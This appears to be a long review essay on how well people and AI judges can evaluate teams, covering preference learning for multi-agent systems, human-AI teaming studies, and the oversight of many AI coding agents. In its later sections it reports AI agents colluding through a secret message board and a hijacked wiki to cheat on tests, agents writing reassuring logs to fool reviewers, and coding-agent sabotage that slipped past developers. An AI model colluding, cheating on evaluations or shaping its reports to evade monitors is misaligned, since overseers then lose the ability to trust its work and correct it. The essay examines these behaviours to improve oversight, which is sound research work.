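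The gain is modest, and the conditions were favourable. The raters were simulated, every rater judged every pair of clips, and each clip showed a single robot. The method assumes that raters make errors independently, and the experiment did not test what happens when the same misleading appearance fools most raters.

Chhan and colleagues also simulated a crowd in which 11 raters wanted a robot to run forward and four wanted it to jump high. The estimated rater weights separated the two groups early in the robot's training but not later, because the robot had learned to do both and the groups no longer disagreed. A careful rater can therefore get a low weight just for having a different goal. If experts disagree about an AI team's log because they have different goals, a method that favours the majority would count the minority's view as error.

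*Motion behaviour recognition dataset collected from human perception of collective motion behaviour* (Abpeikar and Kasmarik, 2023) describes labels based on ratings from 90 people. They watched 16 clips of about ten seconds, each with 200 moving dots. Eight clips had a pattern and eight were random. For each clip, people used three sliders to rate how much the dots were flocking, aligned and grouped. The researchers averaged the ratings and turned each average into a yes-or-no label.

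Individual raters differed, and some saw flocking where they saw neither alignment nor grouping. The average ratings were more orderly, and differed clearly between most of the patterned clips and the random ones. But about 12% of answers were exactly at the midpoint, which could mean "in between", "I can't tell" or an untouched slider. A "cannot judge" button would have helped tell some of these apart.

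Averaging can also produce a label that most raters disagree with. On these sliders, 0 means flocking and 100 means not flocking. If six people answer 40 and four answer 80, the average is 56, so the label is "not flocking" even though most people leaned towards flocking.

The dataset has 4.8 million records, one for each dot at each moment, but all records from the same clip share its labels. With 16 clips, the labels represent only 16 collective judgements on each of the three scales. A program could learn to label unseen moments from those clips very accurately and still fail on a kind of motion that nobody rated.

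In *Iterative transfer learning for automatic collective motion tuning on multiple robot platforms*, Abpeikar, Kasmarik and Garratt (2023) used the labelled data, which took six months to collect, to derive 73 if-then rules that recognise swarming. They used these rules to reward a program for adjusting a simulated swarm until it moved like one, then adapted the system to real robots. If most viewers wrongly took a certain movement for flocking, the program would learn to produce it.

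### Testing for shared errors

Set questions and pooled raters can remove memory lapses, disagreements about what words mean, and individual slips. They don't correct a false belief that all the raters share, or a definition of quality that rewards luck. More raters and better agreement can make these errors harder to notice, because the result looks more certain.

Researchers could look for errors that raters share by mixing in comparisons with a known answer. They could use simulated teams whose performance they have measured over thousands of runs, and include pairs in which the worse team looks tidier or has just won by luck. With 100 such pairs, they could estimate a rater's accuracy to within about ten percentage points. If most raters scored below 50% on these misleading pairs, hiring more of them would make the majority verdict less accurate for teams of that kind, and the researchers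 would have to change the question or what the raters can see. The known answers would depend on the simulator's definition of success, so this test could not reveal a fault that the simulator's designer had also overlooked.

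## Do people's preferences between teams track how well the teams do?

Errors that raters share do the most damage when developers train machines on the raters' choices, because the machines then produce more of whatever the raters wrongly prefer. Training a team this way can also go wrong because a choice between two teams may reveal little about which members deserve the credit.

### How choices become a reward

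Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, trained a program to play each of nine video games. The program first imitated an expert's play. An annotator then watched pairs of clips of the program playing, each clip about 1.7 seconds long, and chose the better one, called them equal, or said they couldn't be compared. A second program, the reward model, learned to predict these choices by giving every moment of play a score. The playing program then practised to raise its predicted score, the annotator compared clips of the new behaviour, and the cycle repeated. A full run used 6,800 comparisons, or about nine hours of work for one person at the paper's assumed rate of 750 an hour.

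The reward model relies on the Bradley-Terry formula. For a team of n members whose contributions add up, the chance that a rater prefers trajectory τ to trajectory τ′ is

$$P(\tau \text{ preferred to } \tau') = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-D}}, \qquad D = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \bigl( R_i(\tau) - R_i(\tau') \bigr)$$

where R<sub>i</sub>(τ) is what member i contributes over the whole trajectory. The choice depends only on the total, D, so one label can't reveal how D divides among the members.

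Suppose that in one recording the first robot finds eight objects while the second stands idle, and in another recording each robot finds three. At one point per object, D is (8 − 3) + (0 − 3) = 2, so a rater prefers the first recording 88% of the time. The rater would be just as likely to prefer it if the first robot had scored 3 points less and the second 3 points more. If the reward model scores each robot separately, standard training fits the rater's choice by raising the score of everything they did in the preferred recording, in proportion to 1 − P. Because 1 − P is the same for both robots, the predicted value of standing idle rises as fast as that of the search that found eight objects.

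More comparisons can correct this. If the first robot behaves identically in two recordings and the second is idle in only one, the first robot's contribution cancels out and the choice depends on the second alone. But this requires data that include such pairs, and the members of a team usually all change their behaviour at once while the team is learning.

Coordination causes a further difficulty because team members' contributions often don't add up. In the two-room search, the second robot's best choice depends on where the first one goes, so no fixed score for its choice of room can always be right. The reward has to depend on what all the robots do together, and ten robots that each choose between two rooms have 1,024 possible combinations of choices.

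### A separate label for each member

*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Agent-Specific Preference* (Mu, Luan and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving each team member its own expert, who chooses the trajectory in which that member served the team better. The second robot's expert could then choose the recording in which that robot found three objects, and the idle robot would no longer share the credit for the other's work. The method, MAGPIE, uses the Bradley-Terry formula to learn a reward for each member, then trains the team on the sum of those rewards. Each member's reward can depend on what all the others do, so the method could in principle handle the choice of rooms.

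Mu and colleagues argue that people struggle to evaluate a whole team and will label it inconsistently, especially when its members have different roles. However, their proof that the method works assumes that an expert approves a change in one member's behaviour exactly when it improves the whole team's expected result, with the other members acting as before. The expert therefore has to predict how the team would have done, which is much of the judgement the method was supposed to make easier. If one robot stood still to hold a door open for another, an expert who mainly watched the robot holding the door could easily mark it down.

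Even with perfect labels, the proof guarantees only a Nash equilibrium, in which no member can improve the team's result by changing its behaviour alone. A team in equilibrium can still perform badly. For example, if two robots must lift a table together and neither is lifting, neither can improve the result by lifting alone.

*Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* also assumes a label for each member, and calculates how much harm wrong labels can do if an attacker alters up to a share ε of the comparisons. It measures the harm by how much the members could still gain by changing their behaviour one at a time. In its more realistic case, the data need to cover only an equilibrium and the changes that single members could make to it. The upper limit on the harm then has one part that shrinks as the number of comparisons grows and another, proportional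 to √ε, that more data doesn't reduce. Cutting the altered share from 4% to 1% therefore only halves the second part.

More labels also create more chances for error. In the theory, a comparison is corrupted if even one of its labels is wrong. If each of ten members gets a label, and each label is independently wrong 5% of the time, 40% of comparisons contain at least one error (1 − 0.95¹⁰). If each label is wrong 10% of the time, the share rises to 65%, and the theory covers only shares below 50%. The theory's limits are for worst-case, deliberate tampering, so random errors may do much less harm.

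### Simulated raters and real ones

Neither of these papers measured how often people choose the wrong team. The work on corrupted labels is theoretical, and the "experts" in Mu and colleagues' experiments were hand-written rules that compared, for example, how close the agents came to their targets and how often they collided. With labels from these rules, MAGPIE did about as well as a standard method trained on the true score in three small simulated tasks. A team can evidently learn from accurate labels for each member, but these would be laborious for people to provide. In each round, MAGPIE needed 300 comparisons per member, or 900 for a team of three, which would take a person over an hour at the speed Ibarz and colleagues assumed.

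Simulated raters are also common in research on single agents. They usually choose whichever trajectory earned more of a reward that the researchers already know. This makes experiments cheap and gives every question a right answer, but it assumes that people can recognise the better behaviour. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) makes its simulated users less perfect by adding five kinds of flawed answer, including mistakes, skipped questions and ties. The designers still decide how the raters go wrong, so a shared liking for tidy formations would affect the results only if the designers included it.

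Results with simulated raters may not hold for people. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) used only simulated labels in its main experiments and tested crowdsourced labels separately. The paper warns that crowdsourced labels may mix the preferences of people who want different things, which could be hard for the tested methods to capture. It leaves learning from several people to future work.

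Other researchers use AI models as raters and ask people to check them. In *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026), a panel of language models scored the trajectories of AI agents, and two people independently chose the better trajectory in a sample of pairs. Kappa was above 0.7 in every category. However, the researchers had already removed pairs where another AI check contradicted the panel, so the people probably saw clearer cases than raters usually do.

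In an early study by Ibarz and colleagues, hired contractors mislabelled between 5% and 10% of comparisons. Most of the experiments used a simulated rater instead, and giving it similar error rates had little effect on performance in most games. The exception was *Montezuma's Revenge*, where even a few wrong labels seriously harmed performance. The contractors watched one agent for less than two seconds at a time, so the error rate for teams could well be higher.

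That figure also leaves out cases in which raters wanted something other than a high score. In *Pong* and *Breakout*, the contractors cared more about whether the program hit the ball than about points. Letting the ball drop sometimes helped the program by that standard, because the restart gave it an easy hit. Human labels led to clearly worse play than simulated ones in both games. Random labelling mistakes can't explain much of the gap, since they did little harm at those rates in most games. A supervisor who rewards robots for staying in contact with each other could similarly teach them to break contact so that they can restore it.

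People may choose a lower-scoring behaviour even when they can see the score. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared animations of simulated robots, with each clip's score shown above it to help with close calls. In some comparisons, most of them preferred the clip with the lower score because the better-scoring movement looked clumsy or indirect. The paper treats this gap as the reason to ask people for their preferences, since a score can omit things they care about. That argument is good when the robot works in a household, because its owner has to live with how it moves, but it is weaker for a search team unless the clumsy movement puts someone at risk.

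Telling raters what counts as good lets researchers distinguish poor judgement from differing preferences. In the user study for *CRED* (2026), participants received such instructions, then made six choices between robot trajectories in each task. The researchers inferred a reward from these choices and correlated it with the one they had set. In a tabletop task, the median correlation was 0.97 when CRED chose the pairs, but 0.75 and 0.51 with two other selection methods. People can therefore convey a stated goal very accurately in a few choices, at least for one robot. The lower figures may reflect uninformative pairs more than bad judgement, because even a correct choice between two nearly identical paths reveals little about what matters.

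Blind comparisons also provide some evidence that people prefer what works. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), three annotators compared trajectories without knowing which training method had produced them or what reward they had earned. Adding reasons to the preference training raised the rate at which annotators preferred the resulting behaviour from 33% to 65% in one setting and from 23% to 67% in another. Task success also improved. These results don't rule out that people often choose wrongly between two trajectories of similar quality.

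Asking raters for many choices at once also makes better use of their time. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues (2025) let experts sort clips into a better group and a worse one, and collected 86.7% more preferences than with pairs. But the clips showed alternative behaviours of a single agent, so the experts did not have to judge how well a team worked together.

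### Partners people like

People come closer to judging teamwork in experiments where they play alongside AI partners. Several of these experiments have used Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see their partner's cards but not their own, and can communicate only through a limited number of hints. The team builds piles of cards in order and scores up to 25 points.

In a 2021 experiment at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, 29 people played with a partner that had learned the game and with one that followed hand-written rules, without knowing which was which. According to MIT's *Artificial intelligence is smart, but does it play well with others?*, teams scored no better with the partner that had learned the game, yet people strongly disliked it. They found it unpredictable and untrustworthy, and felt negatively about it even when the team scored well.

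In a later and much larger study from the same laboratory, *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025), 241 people played four games with each of two partners, drawn from eight types. The first game with each partner was practice. Players then rated their agreement with statements about the partner and the team, and six of the answers made up a teamwork rating from 0 to 35.

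The correlation between a team's average score and its teamwork rating was 0.35. Among teams without a partner that moved at random, the correlation was 0.20, so score accounted for only about 4% of the variation in ratings. Among these teams, those that scored five points higher in the game were rated about one point higher on teamwork, on average.

This is weaker evidence against people's judgement than it seems. Three games involve a good deal of luck in the cards, so people who separated play from results should not have followed the score closely. Each rater was also one of the team's two players, and a strong player can score well with a mediocre partner. Most of the six statements were about understanding, trust and predictability, and only one was about whether the team would perform well in future, so someone could judge performance perfectly and still give a low rating to a partner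 whose intentions they didn't understand.

Players did, however, react to visible blunders. They could press a button when a partner's move seemed questionable, and 43% of the presses that followed a played card were for cards the partner already had enough information to rule out as unplayable. Such moves were rare in games between AI players, so a few obvious mistakes may have shaped opinions of a partner that mostly played well. Siu and colleagues also estimate that when a partner's rate of discarding cards known to be playable is one percentage point higher, its rating is nine points lower. This extrapolates well beyond the data, because the seven non-random partners differed by only half a percentage point on this measure.

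The best predictor of the rating was a measure of how far two AI players' actions depended on each other, with a correlation of 0.33 when the random partner was excluded. People may therefore have noticed something about coordination that the score didn't measure. The comparison slightly favours this measure, because Siu and colleagues fitted a curve to it and straight lines to most of the others.

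People also liked playing with the learned partners of 2025 more. Some of the best-rated ones were trained with a method designed to make them base their moves on the state of the game instead of private conventions. The dislike of the learned partner in 2021 was therefore evidently not a dislike of machine learning in general. The larger study even found comparable ratings for the rule-based partner from 2021 and a version of the learned one. Siu and colleagues think this largely agrees with the earlier result, but it is hard to reconcile with the strong dislike found in 2021.

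Preference and performance agreed better in a video game based on *Overcooked*, in which two cooks share a kitchen and deliver soup. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) had 114 people play 20 one-minute rounds with partners trained in different ways, and asked after every two rounds which partner they preferred. The partner that helped teams deliver the most soup had trained with a wide range of partners, including beginners. People also preferred it to all the main alternatives.

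People also clearly preferred a partner trained with a model of human play to one trained in a group of AI players that all learned together, even though the two partners' teams did not differ significantly in deliveries. They may have noticed better coordination that would have produced more soup if rounds had lasted longer than one minute, or they may have found a more human-like partner more pleasant to play with. Some players reported that certain partners moved around them while others stayed stuck until the player moved out of the way, so these players did notice how well the two cooks' movements fitted together.

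Training agents within a group had been more successful in capture the flag, a competitive game. In 2019, Max Jaderberg and colleagues reported that people who played it rated AI teammates as more collaborative than human ones. The agents also won more often than strong human players, so outcome bias may have raised their ratings.

*Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) developed two questionnaires to measure perceived cooperation in its own right, using data from 409 people. In one of its three studies, 94 people played Hanabi with a human, a rule-based AI and a learned AI. Rating the human on the same scale gives the AI ratings a baseline that the earlier Hanabi studies lacked.

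### Teammates and onlookers

All the players in these experiments judged a team of two that they belonged to, while a supervisor or a paid rater watches from outside. A teammate knows what they were trying to do and whether their partner understood it, but an onlooker has to guess. However, an onlooker can see both members at once and doesn't have to defend their own play when the team fails.

Adapting to a teammate also takes effort. In *Incorporating Human Flexibility through Reward Preferences in Human-AI Teaming* (Bhambri, Verma and colleagues, 2023), 20 people did a cooking task with an AI partner. They took longer to choose each action when they adapted to the partner than when they followed a fixed plan, and they reported more frustration and mental effort. A player could reasonably rate a partner lower for this even if the team delivered more soup, while someone watching a recording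 might not notice the problem.

Training should therefore produce partners that are comfortable to work with if it uses teammates' preferences, and teams that look good from outside if it uses onlookers' preferences, but neither method necessarily produces the best team. Researchers could test how far the two sets of preferences differ by showing recordings of the same games to people who had not played, then comparing both sets with each partner's average score over hundreds of games.

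Both kinds of rater have trouble with a good move that looks like a mistake. Siu and colleagues give the example of the 37th move in a 2016 game of Go between the program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol, which observers first took for an error and later considered decisive. Siu and colleagues suggest either training such moves out of AI teammates, to preserve people's trust, or explaining them in advance. Training them out would make a team easier to like but worse at its task. Explaining them keeps the moves, but people then have to judge whether the explanation is true.

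## What the evidence means for overseeing many AI agents

People who supervise AI agents at work often have to judge explanations too, because an agent's own account may be most of what they see. They read text and status displays instead of watching movement, so only some of the evidence from football and robot swarms applies to them.

### What supervisors look at

Programmers now often run several AI agents side by side. For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 people in their own research organisation who do this regularly. Most ran two to four agents at a time. The most anyone had run side by side was eight, although one person also handed small separate jobs to 20 agents in the cloud.

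Many of them read little of what the agents wrote. They arranged their windows so they could see at a glance which agents were still running, watched for a spinning icon to stop, or asked for summaries. One said, "I'm not looking at code." They usually stepped in because an agent had finished, asked a question, hit an error or taken unusually long. They often missed the questions and errors. None of these signals shows whether the agents' work fits together.

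An AI laboratory runs far more agents than people can review, so software checks their activity first. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers before the human response: probes of the model's internal activity, an AI reviewer, an agent that investigates, and a further automated investigation. In March 2026, LLMBase's *OpenAI Coding Agents Monitoring System Tracks Chain-of-Thought for Misalignment* (2026) described an earlier version, in which the model GPT-5.4 Thinking examined the actions and written reasoning of OpenAI's internal coding agents. OpenAI said at the time that it monitored 99.9% of this traffic and sent the more serious cases to people within 30 minutes.

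OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) adds fixed tests and adversarial audits designed to bring out bad behaviour. The company also uses AI judges to search conversations in which users' mood got worse. OpenAI found that its models were about twice as likely to break its published rules in these conversations as in others. Some of the faults the judges flagged "appeared to be imperceptible to human users". Only an independent check can show whether the judges detected faults that people missed or flagged faults that weren't there.

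### How long the reading would take

In a study by In and colleagues, experts took about 31 minutes to read each of the longer failure logs. At that rate, reading 100 such logs a day would take about 52 hours, or six to seven people working full time. Having three experts read every log, as that study did, would take 155 hours.

These figures may be too high for other kinds of review. The experts had to explain every step they blamed, and someone who only had to say whether the agents worked well together might be quicker. But the logs averaged just 33 steps. *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) points out that agents now run for hours or even days, and that their logs are "not designed for human consumption". If reading time grows in proportion to length, a log of 330 steps would take over five hours to review.

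Supervisors can't read agents' output as fast as the agents write it. Long and colleagues cite measurements in which coding agents wrote 34 to 47 tokens (a token is roughly three quarters of a word) per second, while an adult reads about five. Someone supervising three agents that write continuously could read at most about 5% of their output.

An automated judge reduces the number of logs people have to read, but even one that seems very accurate can leave them with many false alarms. Suppose agents produce 10,000 logs a day and ten contain a serious fault. The judge catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. People then receive about 109 alerts, only nine of them real, and need about 56 hours to read them at 31 minutes each.

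### What carries over from sport and robots

Ensemble perception probably helps little with logs. People can see where a crowd is heading because its members move together in view, but text logs have no visible motion to average. A dashboard can show the agents' status at a glance. Long and colleagues built one that gives each task a card, which is blue while an agent is working, yellow when it needs attention and green when it reports that it has finished. The tool also helps people plan the work and stores summaries of what each agent did.

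Sixteen developers worked on six programming tasks with the tool and six similar ones without it, with 20 minutes for each set. With the tool, they completed 5.7 tasks on average instead of 4.2, and used 3.3 agents at their busiest instead of 2.3. However, they did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting the agents. They also didn't have to review the code, so the experiment can't show whether the tool helped them judge the work. Walker's ellipses had a similar limit, because they left out the swarm's heading.

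The coaches watched a match live and had to rely on memory, whereas a supervisor can search a log for every recorded change an agent made to a particular file. But a search finds only what someone thinks to look for, and only if the log contains it.

Another difference is that people watch a footballer's run directly, while an agent's log contains the agent's own claims about what it did and why, which it may write with its readers in mind. A line that reports a successful test is weaker evidence than the test's output. If developers reward agents for logs that look good to reviewers, the agents may learn to produce reassuring logs whether or not the work is sound. OpenAI's account of its monitoring includes a section on how to avoid giving agents an incentive to hide or evade.

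Outcome bias seems to carry over to programming, where a passing test can mislead people much as a lucky goal does.

### How often people catch an agent's mistakes

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short programming tasks each and a coding agent to help. The agent's first code was correct in two tasks, was wrong and failed an automatic check in two, and was wrong but passed the check in the other two. The instructions had warned that the check covered only basic functions.

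People fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at four or five out of five. They did at least one check of their own in 65 of the 71 cases, but many of these checks could not have revealed the fault. In one task, the code was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's bill but ignored them. Rerunning the supplied example might not show this, but a test with one charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero.

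People recognised the defect in 30 of the 35 cases in which they produced evidence that could reveal it. Most of the difficulty lay in finding the right question to ask, which supports the case for structure. Skill also helped, with advanced programmers fixing 57% of the silent defects and beginners 17%, though these groups had only seven and six members. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, so knowing the work may matter more for supervisors than knowing the agents.

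People improved from 28% in the first half to 51% in the second, after they had seen how their earlier solutions performed. But their alertness may not last. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the drop needs confirming. If it holds, people will be least alert when overseeing agents that are nearly always right.

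These people supervised one agent at a time. Suppose ten agents each write one part of a program, and each part has a 5% chance of a silent defect. Without review, about 60% of programs would have no silent defects. If a supervisor fixes 39% of the defects, this rises to 73%. More than a quarter of programs would still contain a silent defect, even before counting faults in how the parts fit together.

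Automated warnings help only if people act on them. Long and colleagues cite a study of more than 100 developers in which 94% failed to notice sabotage by a coding agent. Even when a monitor explicitly warned them, 56% accepted the malicious code.

People did better in a laboratory where they worked with the agents throughout. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) traces the errors in three experiments that a person ran with several AI agents. An agent called Team Lead introduced the most errors and caught many of its own. Of the errors that their makers missed, the person often caught about as many as Team Lead did. The agents tended to find problems in code and logs, while the person checked whether the results made physical sense. These counts include only errors that someone noticed, so we don't know how many went unnoticed.

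None of these studies measured how often a person supervising several agents notices a fault in their teamwork. Dissanayake and colleagues measured detection rates with only one agent, and Long and colleagues studied several agents without measuring detection rates.

### Faults that no single log shows

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, by Hammond and colleagues (2025), divides group failures into three kinds. Miscoordination means agents with the same goal fail to fit their actions together. Conflict means agents with different goals fail to cooperate where they should. Collusion means agents cooperate in a way that people don't want.

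Someone who reads one log at a time can miss problems that arise from how the agents' actions combine. Two coding agents may each make a sensible change to the same file, and the second change may undo the first. Fourteen of the 16 developers in Long and colleagues' study had already encountered overlapping or conflicting edits before the experiment. Ten agents that compete for the same computer might each resubmit a delayed job, which is reasonable for one agent but jams the machine when all ten do it.

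A group of OpenAI's agents appears to have colluded in spring 2026, while the company was testing their cybersecurity skills. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), they set up a secret message board inside the company's systems and swapped notes on how to cheat. They used it throughout May and June, and staff didn't notice for weeks. Fortune (2026) reports a similar case in which OpenAI's agents took over an outside wiki and used it to share tips for cheating on the company's tests.

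These cases show that collusion can last for weeks at a company that uses AI to monitor its agents, but they don't show which layer of oversight failed. An AI judge that reads one log at a time would miss the same things as a person who reads that way. For example, it might see an agent open a page without seeing that other agents had left messages there.

Comparing every pair of logs is impractical. With 100 agents, reading two 31-minute logs for each of the 4,950 pairs would take over 5,000 hours. But agents can affect each other only through something they share, such as a file, a web page, a message or a limited supply of computing time. Software could list everything that more than one agent used, so that people read only the parts of the logs that involve those shared items.

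### Coordinating, or only acting alike?

Agents that behave alike aren't necessarily coordinating. If 20 copies of the same model all cheat in the same way, they may have shared the idea, or each may have found it independently. Stopping them from communicating would help only in the first case.

Riedl's test, which he applied to the number-guessing groups, looks for coordination in the record of what agents do over time. It has four main steps:

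1. Record each agent's behaviour in every round, along with a measure of the whole group, such as how far the guesses add up from the target.
2. Measure how well the group's present state predicts its next state, then subtract how well each agent's present behaviour predicts that next state alone.
3. Take the agents in pairs, and measure how much their present behaviour together reveals about their future behaviour that neither agent's reveals alone.
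4. Scramble the records and calculate again. Shifting the agents' histories against each other keeps each agent's habits but puts it out of step with the rest. Swapping agents' identities within each round destroys any lasting roles. If the real record scores clearly higher than the scrambled ones, chance and individual habits are unlikely to explain the result.

The second step uses the formula

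$$\Psi = I(V_t; V_{t+1}) - \sum_{i} I(X_{i,t}; V_{t+1})$$

where V is the measure of the group, X<sub>i</sub> is what agent i does, t is the round, and I is the information that one quantity carries about another, in bits. A positive Ψ means that the state of the group predicts something that the agents taken one by one do not.

Suppose two agents each choose between writing code and testing it. In one group, the agents act alike only because both follow the same outside signal, which stays the same from one round to the next 90% of the time. If V is the job they are both doing, its current value carries 0.53 bits of information about its next value. Each agent's current job alone carries the same 0.53 bits, so Ψ is 0.53 − 0.53 − 0.53 = −0.53.

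In another group, each agent's job looks random from round to round, but whether the two agents do different jobs stays the same 90% of the time. If V records whether their jobs differ, its current value again gives 0.53 bits of information about its next value. Neither agent's job alone gives any, so Ψ is +0.53. An observer who watched only one agent would see random switching and miss the division of labour.

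A negative score doesn't rule out coordination, because the formula subtracts shared information repeatedly, once for each agent. Examining the pairs in step three can reveal coordination that this repeated subtraction hides. In Riedl's experiments, giving each agent a persona produced lasting differences among them. When he also told the agents to think about what the others might do, their differences complemented each other in working toward the goal.

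The guessing game suits this test because every move is a number and the group plays many rounds. To apply the test to ordinary logs, someone first has to turn the text into categories or numbers. Gao and colleagues' taxonomy, which sorts what agents do into ten actions such as planning, retrieving and evaluating, could be a starting point, but labelling errors would affect the result. The test also doesn't distinguish good coordination from bad, so a well-run team and a group that colludes could get the same score.

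### How well AI judges match people

Developers often check an AI judge by comparing its answers with people's. Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026) did this in *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* for 65 types of failure, using 397 records from research papers and 1,196 from GitHub, where programmers share code and report faults. Gao and colleagues compared labels for what agents do, but on only 20 sentences from research papers about agents. The table gives Cohen's kappa for both studies.

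| What the judges labelled | AI and a person | Two people |
|---|---|---|
| Type of failure, in records from papers | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Type of failure, in records from GitHub | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Agent's action, ten broad categories | 0.74 | 0.87 |
| Agent's action, 46 narrower categories | 0.71 | 0.72 |

On the GitHub records, the AI agreed with the first person more often than a second person did. This comparison probably overstates the AI's advantage, because AI models had suggested labels during the annotation and the second person worked without seeing those suggestions. The second person also labelled only 150 of the GitHub records. In Gao and colleagues' comparison, the gap between 0.87 and 0.74 amounts to two or three sentences. None of the four figures comes from judging a complete log.

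People also had help reaching these levels of agreement. In their pilot, Li, Bahsoon and Chen found a kappa of only about 0.3 to 0.4, which rose after they clarified the definitions and the rules for borderline cases.

AI models do worse when they have to diagnose a fault in a full log. *BenchTrace* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested two older models, GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B, on 1,821 logs of single agents. The models correctly detected whether a log contained a failure about 94% to 95% of the time, but a model could score well by always reporting a failure if most of the logs contained one. When told where the failure was, GPT-4.1 identified the right kind 56% of the time and Qwen3-32B 45%. Each model noticed, located and correctly diagnosed the failure in fewer than 30% of logs.

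The reference answers in that test also came partly from AI. Two other models labelled the logs and a human expert settled their disagreements, so the expert had nothing to settle if both models made the same mistake.

A study by In and colleagues compared AI models with three experts on logs of whole teams. The researchers ranked the steps in each log by how many experts blamed each one, then scored the models' rankings against that ranking, with 1 being a perfect match. On the longer logs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 and a random ranking scored 0.13. On the shorter ones, the scores were 0.79 and 0.31. The models picked up much of what the experts saw, but less in long logs, where people most need help.

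Even a close match would prove little here, because the experts often blamed different steps. Suppose a person correctly judges whether a team worked well 70% of the time. An AI judge that is always right will agree with this person in 70% of cases. A second AI judge copies the person's verdict 90% of the time and gives the opposite verdict otherwise, whether or not the person is right. It agrees with the person in 90% of cases but is right in only 66% (0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3). A developer who chose the judge that agreed more often with the person would therefore choose the less accurate one.

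Agreement with people is more informative on questions people can check, such as whether an agent deleted a file. For the quality of teamwork, developers could instead test judges on logs with inserted errors, like those in *Who&When Pro*.

### Is human review an anchor or a formality?

One view is that people have to stay in the process because otherwise AI models only check other AI models. A monitor from the same family as the agent may share its blind spots and so approve its mistakes. In and colleagues found some support for this worry, since repeated runs of the same model disagreed with each other much less than different models did. Combining three different models raised agreement with the experts to as much as 0.50 on the longer logs and 0.82 on the shorter ones. Using several kinds of monitor therefore helps, but they may still share some errors, and the person in the X-ray laboratory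 provided a different kind of check.

The opposing view is that human review at this scale is a formality. A supervisor who approves work they cannot read is responsible for it but adds little protection. Dissanayake and colleagues conclude that giving users final approval is not enough for meaningful responsibility, because people often take part in every step without evaluating what matters.

The two views conflict less if human review is used to measure how well the automated judges work, rather than to catch every fault. People can read a random sample of the logs that the judges passed. If they read 300 and find no fault, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the passed logs contain one. At 31 minutes per log, this takes 155 hours, which a company could manage every few months.

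That calculation assumes the readers never miss a fault. If they catch only 39%, as in the programming experiment, finding no faults in the same 300 logs shows only that the share of faulty logs is below about 2.6%. A company can estimate its readers' catch rate by mixing in logs with known faults, which would also show whether the readers are actually checking the logs.

Sampling single logs would still miss faults that appear only between agents. To measure those faults, people would have to sample whole groups. Without software to narrow the search, reading the 3,000 logs from 300 groups of ten agents would take 1,550 hours, or about nine months of full-time work for one person.
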